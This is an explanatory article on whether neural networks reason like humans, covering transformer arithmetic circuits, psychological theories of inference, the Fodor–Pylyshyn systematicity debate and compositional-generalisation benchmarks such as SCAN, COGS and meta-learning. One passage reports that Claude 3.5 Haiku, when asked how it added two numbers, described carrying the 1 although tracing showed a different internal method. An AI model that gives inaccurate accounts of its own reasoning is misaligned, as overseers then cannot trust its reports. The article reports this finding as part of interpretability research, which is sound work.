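# Whether neural networks reason in ways resembling human inference

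## What would it mean for a neural network to reason as people do?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple numerical units. Its behavior comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The best-known neural networks today are language models, which predict the next piece of a text. People use them to answer questions, write programs and prove theorems. These systems often draw correct conclusions from the information they receive, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the process resembles human inference at all.

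The disagreement matters in practice because people ask language models for moral advice. A model that reaches its verdicts by a process unlike human moral thinking might do well on familiar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones. Whether this worry is justified depends on how the network reaches its verdicts, how people reach theirs (which psychologists have not settled), and what counts as a resemblance between the two.

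### From text to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design in which each position in a text can use information from other positions. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. Tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. A prompt of ten tokens enters the network as a sequence of ten vectors.

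These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic components: attention layers, which move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process information within each position. For the question "What month is six months after August?", the vector at the last position starts with almost no useful information. Attention layers bring in information from "six" and "August", and MLP layers combine it. Each layer adds its result to the vector, so earlier results stay available to later layers. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "February" should have a high one. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the procedure.

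During training, the model predicts each next token in enormous amounts of existing text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, and then normally leave the weights fixed. No one specifies how the model should add or argue. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about Anthropic's Claude models, says that models learn their own strategies in training and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

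A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do before it produces any one token. If the model writes out intermediate steps, they become part of the text it processes next, so a long calculation can spread over hundreds of tokens. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write such steps. During this training, the model makes many attempts at problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and the successful attempts are made more likely.

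*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on adding numbers of two, four or six digits. It compared versions of the model from three successive stages of later training, which used imitation of example answers, then preferences between answers, then reward for checkably correct ones. Only the final version did significantly better when it wrote out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points, although its gain did not differ significantly from that of the earliest version. When Dalton gave each version the steps that the others had written, steps from the final version produced more correct answers whichever version received them. Yet Dalton could read information about carries (the 1 that passes to the next column) from the internal activity of the earliest version about as well as from that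 of the last. In this model, reward seems to have improved the written working more than the information available inside. Addition is a narrow test, and the final version sometimes never stopped writing, so the comparison covers only the answers that it finished.

### What people do when they draw a conclusion

Inference means reaching a conclusion from given information, whether that information guarantees the conclusion or only makes it likely. In a deduction, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are true. For example, if the lamp is lit whenever the switch is on, and the switch is on, then the lamp is lit. Induction extends a pattern beyond the cases observed. If the last four bulbs of a brand failed within a year, the next one probably will too. Abduction proposes an explanation for a fact. If the switch is on but the lamp is dark, perhaps the bulb has blown.

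People often withdraw valid conclusions when they learn something new, which is a problem for the view that human deduction is just logic. In standard logic, no new information can force the withdrawal of a valid conclusion. Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin (2015) give an example in *Logic, probability, and human reasoning*. Someone believes that pulling the trigger fires the gun and that somebody pulled it, but then learns that the gun did not fire. Most people drop the conclusion that it fired and look for an explanation, such as that someone had emptied the chamber.

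Psychologists have three main accounts of how people deduce. The one with the oldest roots is the theory of mental rules, which Rips (1994) worked out in detail in *The psychology of proof*. It holds that people know a set of inference rules and reach a conclusion by applying them in sequence, much as a logician builds a proof. *Deductive reasoning* (2010), a survey of the field, lists typical rules: from "A or B" and "not A", infer B; from "if A then B" and A, infer B. These rules depend only on the form of an argument, so its subject matter should make no difference. People should also take longer and make more mistakes on problems that need more steps.

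Johnson-Laird and colleagues hold that people reason by imagining possibilities. Someone who hears that Pat visited England or Italy, or both, builds three mental models: England alone, Italy alone, and both together. A conclusion is valid if no model of the premises contradicts it. Keeping several models in mind strains working memory, which is why some problems are harder than others. The researchers also hold that people represent what is true in each possibility and tend to leave out what is false, and they predict particular mistakes as a result. *Reasoning about possibilities* describes an experiment in which a statement offered two alternatives, one of which was that Jane was kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV. Participants then learned that Jane was kneeling by the fire. Most agreed that she was looking at the TV, which doesn't follow, because the other alternative might be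 the true one.

Supporters of mental models take such errors as evidence against mental rules, since any rule that produced them would contradict the valid rules. The argument is good but not decisive, because rules apply to logical forms, and a defender of rules can reply that people made the mistake earlier, when they converted the sentence into a logical form. Nobody can fully explain how people make that conversion, which weakens this reply.

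The probabilistic account gives up on certainty. Oaksford and Chater (2020), in *New paradigms in the psychology of reasoning*, describe a turn in the field from classical logic towards Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of how evidence should change degrees of belief. Consider "if she insulted him then he's angry." The usual logical treatment makes this true whenever he is angry, insult or no insult, and people usually reject inferences of that kind. On the probabilistic account, a person's confidence in the statement is the probability that he is angry given that she insulted him:

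P(if A then C) = P(C | A) = P(A and C) / [P(A and C) + P(A and not C)]

If he became angry on eight of the ten occasions when she insulted him, our confidence in the statement "if she insults him, he becomes angry" should be 0.8. Occasions when she didn't insult him don't affect this figure.

Judging human reasoning by probability instead of logic changes what counts as a mistake. Many people who are told that some Greeks are men and that some men are athletes conclude that some Greeks are athletes. This inference is logically invalid, since the men who are Greeks need not be the men who are athletes. But under one probabilistic theory it counts as a success, because the chance of finding a Greek athlete is above zero. Oaksford and Chater argue more generally that responses that look wrong by the standards of logic are often rationally justified.

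Different people may reason differently. Markovits (2024), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?*, says there is no real consensus about the underlying processes, and describes a test that separates two strategies. Participants read a rule about an imaginary planet, "if P then Q", learn that Q is true, and judge whether P must be true. They also see 1,000 observations, in which P accompanied Q about 90% of the time in half the problems and about 50% in the other half. Some people accept the conclusion more often at 90%. Others reject it every time, because even one case of Q without P is a counterexample. Under time pressure, people who normally look for counterexamples shift towards using the percentages.

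So "human-like" has no single standard. A network that accepted the 90% conclusions and rejected the 50% ones would match one group of people but not the other, and would match some individuals only when they were in a hurry.

### Three ways to resemble a person

Even if researchers agreed on how people reason, a network could resemble people in one respect and differ in another. It might give the same answers and make the same errors. It might take more steps on problems that slow people down. Or it might perform the same internal operations. The 1988 argument that networks lack the structure of human thought was about this last kind of resemblance.

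A neural network could resemble people in its answers, its effort or its internal operations, and researchers need different evidence for each. Answers are easy to compare. For effort, researchers can compare human response times with the length of a model's chain of thought. For internal operations, they need causal interventions, which are experiments that change part of a network's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

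Two people can reach the same answer through mental operations that have little in common. To add 36 and 59, one person works in columns, adding six and nine to get fifteen, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding three, five and one to get nine. Another has met the sum so often that they remember the answer, 95. Timing might distinguish the two methods, since column addition takes longer as the numbers grow and recall does not necessarily. Timing is less useful with a language model that answers in a single token, because 3 + 4 and 36 + 59 pass through the same number of layers.

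Lindsey and colleagues traced this same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the answer, somewhere near 92. The other used a memorised table of one-digit sums to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, though the trace showed the same two routes. The tracing method replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation, and it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But interventions on the original network support the finding about the table. In a citation where the model was using the same table to predict a year, replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction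 from 1995 to 1998.

How similar a model's reasoning looks to a person's also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model Llama-3.1-8B answers the question about August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Many people might number the months in the same way. But the model's method of addition is much less familiar. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, it represents a number as positions on several circles, which track the number's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and it adds on the circles in parallel. When the researchers changed those positions, the month in the answer changed, although they had to make the signal far stronger than it naturally is.

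Other work finds something closer to the column addition taught in school. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) analyses transformers trained on addition in terms of human subtasks, such as making a carry and using it, though the analysis started from the human method and looked for it in the networks. Finding a carry in a network does not show that the network uses it. Dalton tested this in Olmo by swapping the carry information between pairs of problems and checking whether the answer changed exactly as column addition predicts. Across 64 pairs, one technique succeeded 1.6% of the time in the earliest version of Olmo and 12.5% in the final one, and another technique never succeeded. The carries may play little part in the answer, or the swaps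 may have been made in the wrong place.

### Being good at reasoning and reasoning like a person

Language models can outperform people by different means, just as a pocket calculator adds better than any child but gives us no evidence of how children add. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) discusses sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which a reader has to match each verb with the right noun. People find this harder as more words intervene, because their memory is limited. A transformer can draw on all the earlier text in its context window. In one study that Lappin reviews, a large model given a few example sentences beat people on nearly all such structures, so making it more like a human reader would have worsened its performance.

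A network can also make the same mistake as people through a different process. It might conclude that some Greeks are athletes because similar arguments are common in the human writing it was trained on, without imagining any possibilities or estimating any probabilities. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared process when the network's error rate rises and falls with people's across many new problems, but even then a different process could produce the same pattern.

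Language models' abilities have also improved faster than their resemblance to people. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 language models 258 psychology experiments, mostly on common-sense reasoning, and measured how closely the models' average answers tracked people's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.59 on experiments presented as text, while the comparable score between two groups of people was 0.93. Newer and larger models came closer to people, but much more slowly than their scores rose in mathematics and programming.

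Where this can be checked, the data don't favour the explanation that the models diverge from the participants because they reason better. Only 11 of the experiments had reported accuracy figures. On those, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that the researchers examined most closely, got 73% right against 79% for people, a difference too small to be significant. It also matched people more closely on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This is to be expected where people are mostly right, since a model that answers correctly will then usually agree with them. Many of the other experiments asked for judgements with no answer key, such as how much blame someone deserves. A high score in mathematics gives little reason to expect a model to agree with people on those.

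## Why was it argued that neural networks cannot explain human reasoning?

Long before today's language models, critics argued that a network could match human answers perfectly without explaining much about human thought. The best-known version of this argument appears in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network. They defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, as an ordinary computer does.

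Both sides agreed that minds contain representations, internal states that stand for things in the world, but they disagreed about how representations relate to each other. On the classical view, a complex representation contains simpler ones as parts, just as the sentence "Ann left and Bill stayed" contains "Ann left", and mental processes respond to this structure. In a connectionist network, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood it, representations are related only causally, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in another.

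Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This one rule covers every conjunction, including new ones. The network has a node labelled "A and B" connected to a node labelled "A", so activity in the first produces activity in the second. Although the label "A and B" contains "A" as a part, the node doesn't, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs. Spreading each representation over many units doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the individual units need not stand for anything.

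### Four features of thought

The oldest argument for the classical view is based on productivity, people's apparent ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences with a finite brain. A finite set of rules can achieve this if the rules apply to their own results, so that "A and B" can become part of "(A and B) and C". Proponents assume that limited memory and time, rather than limited knowledge of the language, keep people from understanding infinitely many sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn supported this by observing that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. A classical computer can likewise be given more memory without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes its pattern of connections and therefore the machine itself.

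Connectionists rejected the assumption that people can, in principle, understand an unlimited number of sentences, an ability called productivity. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the movement, cited "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but very hard to follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow other nested phrases, such as "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". They then set productivity aside because they thought they could reach the same conclusion from a premise that was harder to deny.

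Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematicity, the property that a mind able to think one thought can also think its structural relatives. No native speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A tourist relying on a phrase book, by contrast, might know how to order coffee but not how to say that it is raining. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that thought is systematic too, even in animals. If an animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they expected that it could also learn the reverse. The classical view predicts this because the two thoughts have the same parts, combined by the same rules. A network might have one unit for "John as lover" and another for "the girl as loved", but it would need a further unit for "John as loved", and nothing in the design guarantees that it will have one.

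Compositionality is the property that the meaning of a whole is fixed by its parts and the way they are combined. It explains why thoughts such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are also related in meaning, since "loves" must contribute about the same thing to both. Inference depends on compositionality too. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something different in each premise, the conclusion would not follow.

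The last feature is inferential coherence, which means people who can draw one inference can draw others of the same logical form. Someone who infers P from "P and Q" will also infer it from "P and Q and R". A connectionist could build a network that draws both inferences, but could just as easily build one that handles premises with one, three or five parts and fails on those with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn maintained that no minds work like the second network.

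Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that all these problems arise because a network merely has a list of representations, while a classical system generates them from parts and rules. A list can include or omit any representation. A connectionist could decide to build only networks without gaps. Their answer was that a theory of the mind can't just stipulate that minds have no gaps, but has to describe a mechanism that prevents them.

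### Four sentences and a lookup table

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate the point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "saw", then aRb means "Ann saw Bill". The simplest way to build a speaker of this language is probably a lookup table with four rows, each pairing a whole sentence with its meaning. The table never makes a mistake, so from the outside, a speaker who uses it looks the same as one who understands names and verbs.

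Suppose every speaker anyone has ever met has all four sentences. The table doesn't explain why. Each sentence can be present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tables, and 15 of them lack at least one sentence. A table without bRa still works for the other three.

Suppose instead that speakers follow the rule that any name they know, followed by R and any name they know, makes a sentence. A speaker who knows the names a and b can form aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, while a speaker who knows only a can form only aRa. Under this rule, nobody can form aRb without also being able to form bRa. If a speaker who knows both names learns a third, the rule gives nine sentences, whereas the table needs five new rows, any of which could be left out.

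Goodale and Mascarenhas claim that describing a table only as a table can't explain why it is always complete. They don't claim that the brain must store the rule. A table may be the most efficient way to do the job for so small a language.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism did not explain why minds always behave systematically. They never denied that networks could do so, but a network can behave systematically without its design explaining why it must.

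Behaviour is still good evidence about what a network has learned. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs there are 100 million sentences of the form "Ann saw Bill", far too many to learn one at a time. A network that correctly handled a large random sample of new ones would almost certainly have learned something more like a rule than a table of memorised sentences. Its success wouldn't explain why training had produced the rule, or show whether training would do so again.

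### Are people as systematic as the argument requires?

One reply is that people's understanding of language is not fully systematic either. Someone can know the words "kicked" and "bucket" without knowing that "kicked the bucket" means "died". Fodor and Pylyshyn treated idioms as exceptions and admitted that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. They also conjectured, without offering data, that animal thought is systematic.

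Their claim about inference is the most vulnerable. Inferring one part of a conjunction from the whole is among the easiest inferences. With harder ones, people often accept one argument and reject another of the same form, as they did in Markovits's experiment when the percentages changed.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that people can have a systematic ability even if they don't always use it systematically. A person who once had a bad experience with someone called Bill may react oddly to a sentence about a Bill, but he still understands it. This reply is reasonable, but it could weaken their case against neural networks. If people's lapses don't count against their underlying ability, defenders of networks can argue the same about networks' lapses, so there must be some independent way to decide which lapses to excuse.

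The reply weakens the claim that human thought is systematic everywhere. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, describe it as common ground that some parts of human cognition are systematic and others are not. But even if related abilities only usually occur together, a theory of the mind should still explain why.

### Do symbol systems explain it any better?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that the classical view doesn't explain systematicity either. Phillips and Wilson illustrate this with two grammars. One generates all four sentences about who loves whom among John and Mary. The other generates all of them except "Mary loves John". It might have one rule that lets John love either person and another that lets Mary love only herself. Both grammars build sentences from parts, so building from parts doesn't guarantee systematicity. The classical theorist has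 to add the assumption that minds use grammars like the first one.

Aizawa considers such an addition ad hoc, meaning that it is unconnected to the core of the theory and is made only to fit the data. Phillips and Wilson compare it to the epicycles that astronomers added to planetary orbits to preserve the theory that everything circles the Earth.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbol systems are systematic by default. To block "Mary loves John", a grammar needs extra restrictions, which make it more complicated and need their own justification. This distinguishes a grammar from a list, since a list with a gap is no more complicated than a complete one. But the argument assumes that minds tend to have the simpler grammar. If that assumption is acceptable, a connectionist could claim that training tends to find simple solutions, and that these are the systematic ones. The connectionist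 would have to show that this is true of real networks, but the explanation would have the same form.

Phillips and Wilson try to avoid the extra assumption with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the maps between them. Given a set of lovers and a set of loved people, each containing John and Mary, the "product" is a collection P with one map that picks out the lover and another that picks out the loved person. For any other collection with two such maps, there must also be exactly one map into P that keeps each item's lover and loved person the same.

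Only a set that contains every pair exactly once meets this condition. If P lacked the pair (Mary, John), an item with Mary as lover and John as loved could not be mapped to anything in P. If P contained that pair twice, the item could be mapped to either copy, so the map would not be unique. The definition therefore needs no separate assumption to rule out missing or duplicate pairs.

Phillips and Wilson's full explanation uses a more general construction, the adjunction, to derive the systematic collection as the only possible one. Phillips (2021), in *A category theory principle for cognitive science*, says that such constructions explain why cognition is systematic, and not just how. The mathematics shows that a complete set follows from the definition, but not why a brain should contain structures that satisfy it, so part of the original question remains. It also doesn't favour symbols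 over networks, since both can realise a product, as Phillips and Wilson note.

### Can a network have structured representations?

Another reply is that Fodor and Pylyshyn misdescribed networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had tried many times to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

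The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a network with one vector for each role, such as lover or loved, and one for each person who can fill a role. The network combines these vectors to represent who loves whom. According to Phillips and Wilson, further operations can recover the original vectors for John and Mary from the result, although the vectors don't literally appear in it as the names do in a sentence. A network that can represent "John loves Mary" in this way has everything it needs to represent "Mary loves John".

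Smolensky's model answers the claim that a network's representations can't have parts. Whether it meets the demand for an explanation is less clear, because he chose a design that would produce the structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that he accepted this part of the argument, agreeing that what symbols provide almost automatically takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists his model and one by the philosopher David Chalmers among several proposed answers to the challenge, and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

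Today's language models fall between the toy network and Smolensky's design. A transformer receives "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" as much the same learned vectors in a different order, and it applies the same weights at every position. The two sentences share parts from the start, unlike the nodes in the toy network. But the design does not force later layers to treat John the same way in both sentences, so whether they do depends on what the model learned in training.

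### What if the network runs a symbol system?

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program. They compared this to geology, where modeling the molecules that make up rocks does not replace the theory of rocks. Networks might likewise describe how the brain carries out classical, symbol-based thinking, while psychology continued to study the symbols.

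*Systematicity redux* argues that connectionists face a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a symbol system, connectionism is not an alternative to the classical view. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) disputes the argument behind this dilemma, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

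If neural networks reason by implementing a symbol system, connectionism would fail as a rival to the classical theory, but networks could still reason like people. If the classical view is right and training leads a network to implement the same symbol system that people use, the network shares people's internal operations at the level psychologists care about. The 1988 argument can't rule this out for any particular network, so researchers have to examine what the network has learned.

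### What would meet the challenge now?

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed that a special training method had met the challenge. Two groups disagreed and asked for different kinds of evidence.

Goodale and Mascarenhas want both systematic behaviour and an explanation of it. A network that interprets one expression correctly should also interpret minor variations of it. Its success shouldn't depend on which arbitrary words are assigned to which meanings, and it should be able to learn other grammars equally well. Even a network that performed exactly like the human participants would not satisfy them, because they also want to know why such a system must have related abilities together. They believe that networks without built-in constraints modelled on symbol systems currently provide neither the behaviour nor the explanation. However, they do not defend everything in the 1988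 paper, and say there are excellent reasons to doubt its claim that networks can at best implement a classical mind.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, ask for representations built from parts and for operations that respond to the structure of those representations. As evidence, they would accept either direct inspection of a network's internal representations or comprehensive tests on out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from those in training. They still count a network as systematic if it learns a rule incorrectly but applies its version consistently. They are more concerned about erratic errors, where a network handles one case correctly and fails on another with the same structure.

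In their view, a single systematic network would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who allowed that such networks could exist, but a training method that reliably produced them would contradict the main criticism. This seems a fair standard, because reliable training would be the kind of mechanism for preventing gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded in 1988. Goodale and Mascarenhas could still ask why the training works, but researchers could test whether it works without knowing why, by training many networks and giving them combinations they had never seen.

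## Can neural networks combine known parts in new ways?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle combinations of known parts when those combinations were missing from a network's training data. Researchers must know exactly which combinations the data contained to test for it. This is hard to know for a language model trained on a large share of the internet, so most of these experiments train small networks from scratch on artificial languages.

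### SCAN and the word "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command translates into a series of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A few rules cover every command. For example, the translation of "x twice" is the translation of x written two times.

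The researchers tested recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and dominated machine translation in 2017. When they picked the test commands at random, the best network got 99.8% right after training on 80% of the commands, and a network trained on only 4% got about 93%.

Choosing test commands at random makes the test weak, because nearly every piece of a test command also appears in the training commands. For a stricter test, Lake and Baroni included "jump" in training only by itself, paired with JUMP. They included the other verbs in all their combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". Then they tested the network on commands like "jump twice". Anyone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean should find this easy. They tried 180 versions of the network, and the best got 1.2% right.

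The same experiment with "turn left" went much better, with a best score of 90.3%. This is probably because LTURN also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had plenty of evidence about how to use it. JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump". The remaining mistakes were still strange, such as when one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

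The test may have been unfair, since a network that meets "jump" only in isolation has no evidence that it is a verb like "walk". To address this, Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. So the networks could generalise, but their accuracy rose gradually with the number of examples, whereas a learner that had found the rule would have applied it to every command at once.

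Networks also struggled to produce answers longer than those they had seen in training. After training on commands that needed at most 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% right on commands that needed 24 to 48. Part of the problem was that networks stopped too early. When the researchers forced the same network to produce answers of the right length, it got 60.2% right.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which networks had to combine the familiar words "jump", "around" and "right" into "jump around right". It found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but the researchers who ran it still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

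### From commands to English sentences

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. The network must translate each sentence into a logical formula that records who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula describes an eating event, with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. In the training sentences, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but the test includes it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Children as young as 20 months can use a noun in a new role like this.

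COGS tests 21 kinds of generalisation. In 18 of them, the network has to use a word in a new place within a familiar sentence structure. The other three involve new structures. For example, the training data include "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but phrases like "on the plate" never describe the subject of a training sentence, as they do in the test sentence "The cake on the table burned".

The networks, which included a transformer, got 96–99% right on new sentences of familiar kinds but only 16–35% on the generalisation test, and almost nothing right on the new structures. Scores also varied between runs of the same design, with a standard deviation of six to eight percentage points, although the runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Training was far from reliable enough to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. Making the transformer five times larger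 didn't help. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped, but that remedy applied only to the tests on words.

Some of this failure may come from how COGS scores answers. A formula counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly, and *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of notation greatly affect scores. A network might lose marks even when its formula has the right meaning.

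The tests on words are also less demanding than they look. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022), they amount to filling fixed templates. A network that has learned the pattern "The baby liked the ___" only needs to put "hedgehog" in the gap. To handle a new structure, the network has to build a template it has never used. Much of the later argument about whether networks had become systematic depends on the difference between new words and new structures.

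### Practice at learning new languages

Six years after SCAN, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported much better results with an ordinary transformer trained in a different way. The method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a network on thousands of tiny languages so that it gets better at working out a new one from a few examples.

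Training consists of 100,000 episodes, each with its own language. A program invents the language by assigning colours to four words and rules to three others. It then writes 14 study examples, which are phrases translated into coloured circles, and 10 queries, which are phrases without translations. The network receives the study examples and a query as one input and produces a row of circles. An algorithm compares the row with the intended answer and adjusts the network's weights. The same words have different meanings in the next episode, so the network improves by learning a general procedure for extracting meanings from the study examples and combining them, rather than by memorising the meaning of a word such as "dax".

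After training, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network a language that was not in the training data. The network can learn this language only from the study examples in its prompt. Learning from new information in a prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

In one version of the language that Lake and Baroni used for their main test, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" translates to blue green red green, because "blicket" is applied first, giving green red green, and "kiki" then moves blue to the front.

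The researchers also trained the same kind of transformer in the usual way, on only the 14 study examples of this language. It got every query wrong in all ten training runs, even though the researchers stopped each run at the most favourable point.

### How closely the network matched people

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people recruited online. The study examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. The participants gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned to them. On answers longer than any in the study examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. The most systematic of the trained networks got everything right when it gave only its most probable answer.

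The network's mistakes matched people's less well. A common mistake was to produce exactly one circle for each word, as if the words for rules were just more colours. This accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. Another was to keep the circles in the same order as the words when "kiki" required a swap. This accounted for 23.3% of people's errors on phrases with "kiki" and 13.8% of the network's.

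The similar overall scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lake and Baroni trained this network to make mistakes. They used the right answer as the target for 80% of the training queries and a wrong answer of a kind people give for the other 20%, choosing the proportion to approximate human accuracy. The network's success in predicting which queries people found hard is more informative, with a correlation of 0.79, although there were only ten queries.

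They also built a symbolic model that had the correct rules from the start and the same tendencies to err. They then calculated how probable each model made the participants' answers. The log-likelihoods were nearly equal, at −357.2 for the symbolic model and −358.1 for the network. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that people do this task the way the network does rather than by applying explicit rules.

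The network did better on a looser task, in which 29 other people guessed the translations of seven phrases without any examples. Seventeen of them used one circle per word, kept the word order and gave different words different colours. A network trained on some participants' guesses predicted the remaining participants' guesses much better than the symbolic model did. The symbolic model had only the three tendencies the researchers wrote into it, while the network could learn other patterns in people's answers.

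MLC also improved results on the older benchmarks. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of the verbs between episodes, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in the next. After this training, the network got 0.22% of the "jump" commands wrong, compared with 99.27% for the same transformer without the training. On the 18 word-based tests in COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

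Meta-learning seems to explain only part of the progress on COGS since 2020. Kim and Linzen's transformer averaged 35% over all 21 tests and scored almost nothing on three of them, so it averaged about 41% on the other 18. Without any meta-learning, Lake and Baroni's transformer reached almost 94% on the same 18. One difference is that Lake and Baroni trained for a fixed and fairly long time, whereas Kim and Linzen stopped once results on familiar sentences no longer improved. For meta-learning, Lake and Baroni also supplied some of the grammar by deciding which words were common nouns, names or verbs and swapping meanings only within those groups.

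All these successes involve new words and new combinations of words. MLC's error rate was 100% on SCAN's longer commands and on the three COGS tests with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC works when a new episode resembles the episodes used in training, even if its phrases are new.

### What happened with new queries

Lake and Baroni published their trained networks, and Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version trained only on correct answers, because it had generalised best. They kept the language and the study examples from the original test, generated 100 new queries, and tried each query with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the queries right under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

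They looked closely at one query, "c1 surround ch after ch thrice". The English words stand for the three rules described above, so "surround" is "blicket", "after" is "kiki" and "thrice" is "fep". In the query, ch is a colour whose word appears only by itself in the study examples, and c1 is a colour whose word also appears with the rules. If c1 is red and ch is blue, "red surround blue" gives red blue red, and "blue thrice" gives blue blue blue. "After" swaps the two groups, so the right answer is blue blue blue red blue red.

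| The network's answer | Study examples in the original order | Study examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Blue blue blue red blue red (correct) | 46% | 64% |
| A red at each end, blues between | 24% | 22% |
| Blues first, two reds at the end | 30% | 14% |
| Blues, then one red, then one blue | 0% | under 0.1% |

The answers with a red at each end may come from grouping the phrase as "red surround (blue after blue thrice)", which gives red, four blues and another red. This misreading is understandable, but the rules of the language don't permit it because "surround" applies only to single colours. No grouping of the words produces the wrong answers in the last two rows.

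Lake suggested shuffling the study examples, in case the network had trouble with one particular order. Accuracy improved, as the table shows. But the order has no bearing on what the words mean, so a systematic learner should do equally well with any order. The choice of held-out colour shouldn't matter either, but with the original order, the network got this query right 62% of the time when green was held out and 16% when yellow was.

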